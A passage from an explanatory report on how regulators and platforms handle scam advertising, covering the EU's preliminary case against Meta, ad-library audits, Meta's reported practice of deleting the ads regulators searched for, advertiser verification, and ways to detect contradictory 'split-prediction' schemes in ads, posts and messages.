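The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to do this for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of deceptive ads that EU users saw billions of times. The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for example by verifying advertisers, and to make it easier for users to report large numbers of suspected scams.

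Meta "firmly" rejected the European Commission's findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and said it had taken down 159 million ads and 16 million accounts linked to scams in the past year. The removals show a large effort, but not how many scam ads remained. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue of $200 billion.

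Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 includes a duty on the largest social media and search services to use proportionate systems against fraudulent ads. The duty depends on Ofcom, the communications regulator, listing the services it covers and issuing codes of practice. The act counts an ad as fraudulent if it invites people to invest without legally required authorization, so a platform could act before any prediction failed. But the act doesn't require a public ad library, so outsiders would have less chance to find contradictory predictions.

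Taiwan and Singapore require platforms to verify advertisers. Taiwan began with financial ads in 2023, extended the rule to all ads the next year, and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Hong Kong's regulators settled for a voluntary charter.

### What audits of ad libraries have found

Ad libraries worked poorly soon after the DSA's rules took effect. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, and the research company CheckFirst tested the libraries of large platforms. Mozilla's *X’s transparency tools ‘an utter disappointment’* describes missing data, software errors and badly designed features. CheckFirst reported that only 5 of the 14 platforms let users reach the library from the main interface.

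*Stress Testing Advertising Repositories*, a later ÖIAT study in Austria, tested whether ads were missing from platforms' ad libraries. Researchers noted ads they saw in their own feeds and then searched for them in the library. In March 2026 they could find hardly any ads in Snapchat's library, and those they found lacked the other information the law requires. The library improved significantly after an update in April. In 2024, Snapchat's data on American political ads had been detailed enough to reveal ZIP codes, so a platform's good record with political ads is weak evidence of how complete the rest of its library is.

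Finding a suspicious ad also does little good if the platform leaves it up. BEUC's *Consumer groups file complaint against Meta, TikTok and Google running scam ads* reports that consumer groups in 13 countries flagged nearly 900 suspected ads between December 2025 and March 2026. The platforms took down 27% of the ads and rejected or ignored 52% of the reports. Some rejections may have been correct, since the groups only suspected that the ads broke the law, but platforms are wrong to ignore any report.

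### How Meta changed what searches found

Meta has a financial reason to remove scam ads slowly. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reports, based on internal documents, that scam ads Meta considers "high risk" bring in as much as $7 billion a year. That would be about 4% of its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

The same documents describe how Meta responded when Japanese regulators began using its ad library to judge how well it was controlling scams:

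1. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads.
2. They ran the same searches repeatedly.
3. They deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, from both the library and the platform.

Staff wrote that the aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they found fewer than 100 in a week, and none on the last four days. A Japanese legislator told the press that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rules that Meta had feared. Meta then used the method in other markets, including the United States and Europe.

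Meta made searches of its ad library show only active ads by default, which removed past scams from the results. Managers proposed ending keyword searches, but Meta decided against it because regulators might object.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters this was not misleading, because ads deleted from the library also disappear from the platform. He said fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform, and that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

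Deleting the scam ads that regulators are likely to find makes their searches a poor measure of the rest, although Stone is right that deleting a scam ad protects people, whatever the reason for deleting it. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 500. Deleting those 500 would reduce the regulators' count to zero but the number of scam ads by only 5%, so the search results would be a selected record of Meta's performance.

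Regulators can avoid this problem by changing their search terms without notice or by drawing a random sample from the full data. They can also start from ads in real users' feeds, as the Austrian researchers did. These methods would also reveal whether a platform gave regulators cleaner search results than everyone else, a form of equivocation. Reuters did not report that Meta had done this.

### Verifying advertisers

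Advertiser verification is the measure with the most evidence behind it. Reuters reports that Meta's own tests found an immediate drop in scam ads of up to 29% in markets that required it. Taiwan's government reported that investment scams fell by 96% and impersonation by 94% over the past year. But Taiwan had also started scanning ads with AI and opened a website where citizens could report fraud, so verification explains only part of the drop.

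When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the advertiser's ads more often in other countries. Meta's staff concluded that verifying advertisers in one country would move the harm from scam ads to other countries unless the company verified advertisers worldwide.

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Based on 2024 revenue, that would be a loss of up to about $7.9 billion, roughly four times the cost of verification, though some of the lost revenue would have come from fraud. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said that 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers, which makes it harder to argue that universal verification is impractical.

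Verifying advertisers' identities helps against a split-prediction scheme mainly by making it harder to run contradictory ads under unrelated names. It doesn't show that an advertiser is honest. A shell company can pass an identity check, and the fraudsters who made genuine filings with the SEC could probably have passed one too. Future Coalition PAC used its real name, but voters couldn't tell from it who had funded the group.

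### Grouping all the ads from one advertiser

An ad library would be more useful against split predictions if it grouped each advertiser's ads about the same event. An advertiser with 1,000 ads has 499,500 pairs of ads, too many for a person to compare. Software could sort the ads by event and date, then pick out predictions that can't both be true. AI would help because two ads can contradict each other without sharing any words.

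Ads should be grouped by the person or company they are for, not by who paid for them. An advertising agency may pay for the ads of two rival forecasters who honestly disagree, and grouping by payer would make the agency look like a fraudster. The DSA requires platforms to disclose both names when they differ, so large platforms should already have this information for their EU ads.

Testing several wordings of the same ad is ordinary marketing, so an ad library should flag only contradictory predictions from the same advertiser, for a person to check. For example, it should flag "the index will rise in March" and "the index will fall in March", but not harmless variations such as "Our forecast for March" and "See what we expect in March".

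Someone could run each branch on a different platform, so that no single ad library contained two contradictory ads. Grouping those ads across platforms would require a shared way to identify advertisers, such as company registration numbers. CheckFirst has proposed a common format for ad data, which would make libraries easier to combine.

### Deletion histories and labels for automated accounts

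Ad libraries cover paid ads, but a forecaster can also post predictions for free and delete the wrong ones, as the World Cup account did. A platform could show how many posts an account has deleted and when. A visitor who saw four correct predictions and a note that the account had deleted 30 posts the same day would have good reason to doubt them. The count should include deleted posts that were made while the account was private.

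People also delete posts because of typing errors, harassment or embarrassment, and they may have a legal right to have their personal information erased. Publishing the deleted text would harm many of them. A count of deleted posts, with dates, would reveal much less, and a platform could limit it to accounts that sell predictions or investment advice. Platforms could disclose more about edits, by showing the old wording next to the new, because the author has chosen to leave the post up.

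A forecaster could get around a deletion count by posting each prediction from a different account and abandoning the accounts whose predictions were wrong. To detect this, platforms would need to link accounts controlled by the same forecaster, which they may be able to do using device, phone number or payment data that outsiders can't see.

Labels for automated accounts would help people recognize fake enthusiasm in a chat group like OPCOPRO's, where a newcomer would see that nearly all the members were automated. But fraudsters won't label their own accounts, so the platform would have to detect them, and people may trust an unlabeled account more than they should. Labels also wouldn't help with split predictions, because they don't show whether an account, automated or not, sends contradictory predictions to different people.

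### Objections from advertisers and platforms

Companies have gone to court to avoid publishing the information that Article 39 requires. *Advertising Transparency Under the EU Digital Services Act* (Prescott, 2026) describes three cases in which they asked for temporary relief. Amazon argued that a public library would reveal business secrets to competitors and drive advertisers away. The EU's Court of Justice replied that advertising made up only 7% of Amazon's revenue and that Amazon had not shown its predicted losses were likely.

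The owners of the pornography sites Pornhub and XVideos raised a stronger objection, that publishing advertisers' names would let campaigners identify and harass those advertisers, including performers who advertise their own channels. The court rejected the Pornhub argument because the company had raised it too late. In the XVideos case, it called the risk speculative and said that in a request for temporary relief it could consider only harm to the company itself.

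These rulings did not settle whether publishing a performer's name is fair. An ad library could protect performers by giving their names only to regulators and showing the public a verified but anonymous identifier that still links all of one advertiser's ads. Sellers of investment advice have a much weaker claim to anonymity, since customers need their names to check whether they are authorized.

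### Encrypted chats and email

None of these measures covers the private messages where a split-prediction scheme would most likely run. An ad may bring people into a chat, but the ad library shows only the ad. If the chat is end-to-end encrypted, the company that runs the service can't read the messages, so it can't compare what different people were sent. Email providers can often read messages, but recipients are spread across many providers, and a public archive of everyone's email would invade their privacy.

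Requiring chat apps to scan messages before encrypting them would expose everyone's conversations to search. It would also have the same weakness as other filters that check one message at a time.

Metadata, such as who sent a message, when, and to how many people, could reveal the scheme without the text of the messages. Suppose a sender emails 100,000 people, and one provider handles 30% of them. If the sender drops a random half of the list after each round, the provider will see about 30,000 recipients in the first round, 15,000 in the second and 7,500 in the third. An honest newsletter may drop inactive readers, but it has little reason to drop half of its list after every event, including people who opened every message.

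This would not detect the version in which each recipient gets a single email with all the predictions. A sender could also disguise the halving by using a new account for each round. Chat services have similar information about accounts and groups, but collecting more of it reduces users' privacy, since metadata can reveal who someone's friends, doctors or lawyers are.

When someone reports a message in an encrypted chat, their device can send the company a readable copy while everyone else's messages stay protected. The company would then have to compare reports about the same sender.

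Email and chat companies may get better evidence from spam reports than regulators get from complaints. People complain to a regulator after losing money, but they report a message as spam because they didn't want it. If one in 1,000 recipients reported the first prediction (an assumed rate), a list of 100,000 would produce about 100 reports, roughly 50 for each version. A company that compared the reports could find the contradiction before the event, if it could tell that the same person had sent both versions.

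Recipients could also make the comparison without the company's help. A consumer group or regulator could invite people to forward unsolicited predictions, then tell them whether anyone else had received the opposite prediction from the same sender. The organizer would need to verify the messages, since a rival could submit a forgery to discredit an honest forecaster. Many emails carry a digital signature from the sender's domain, which would help verify them, but a screenshot of a chat is very weak evidence.
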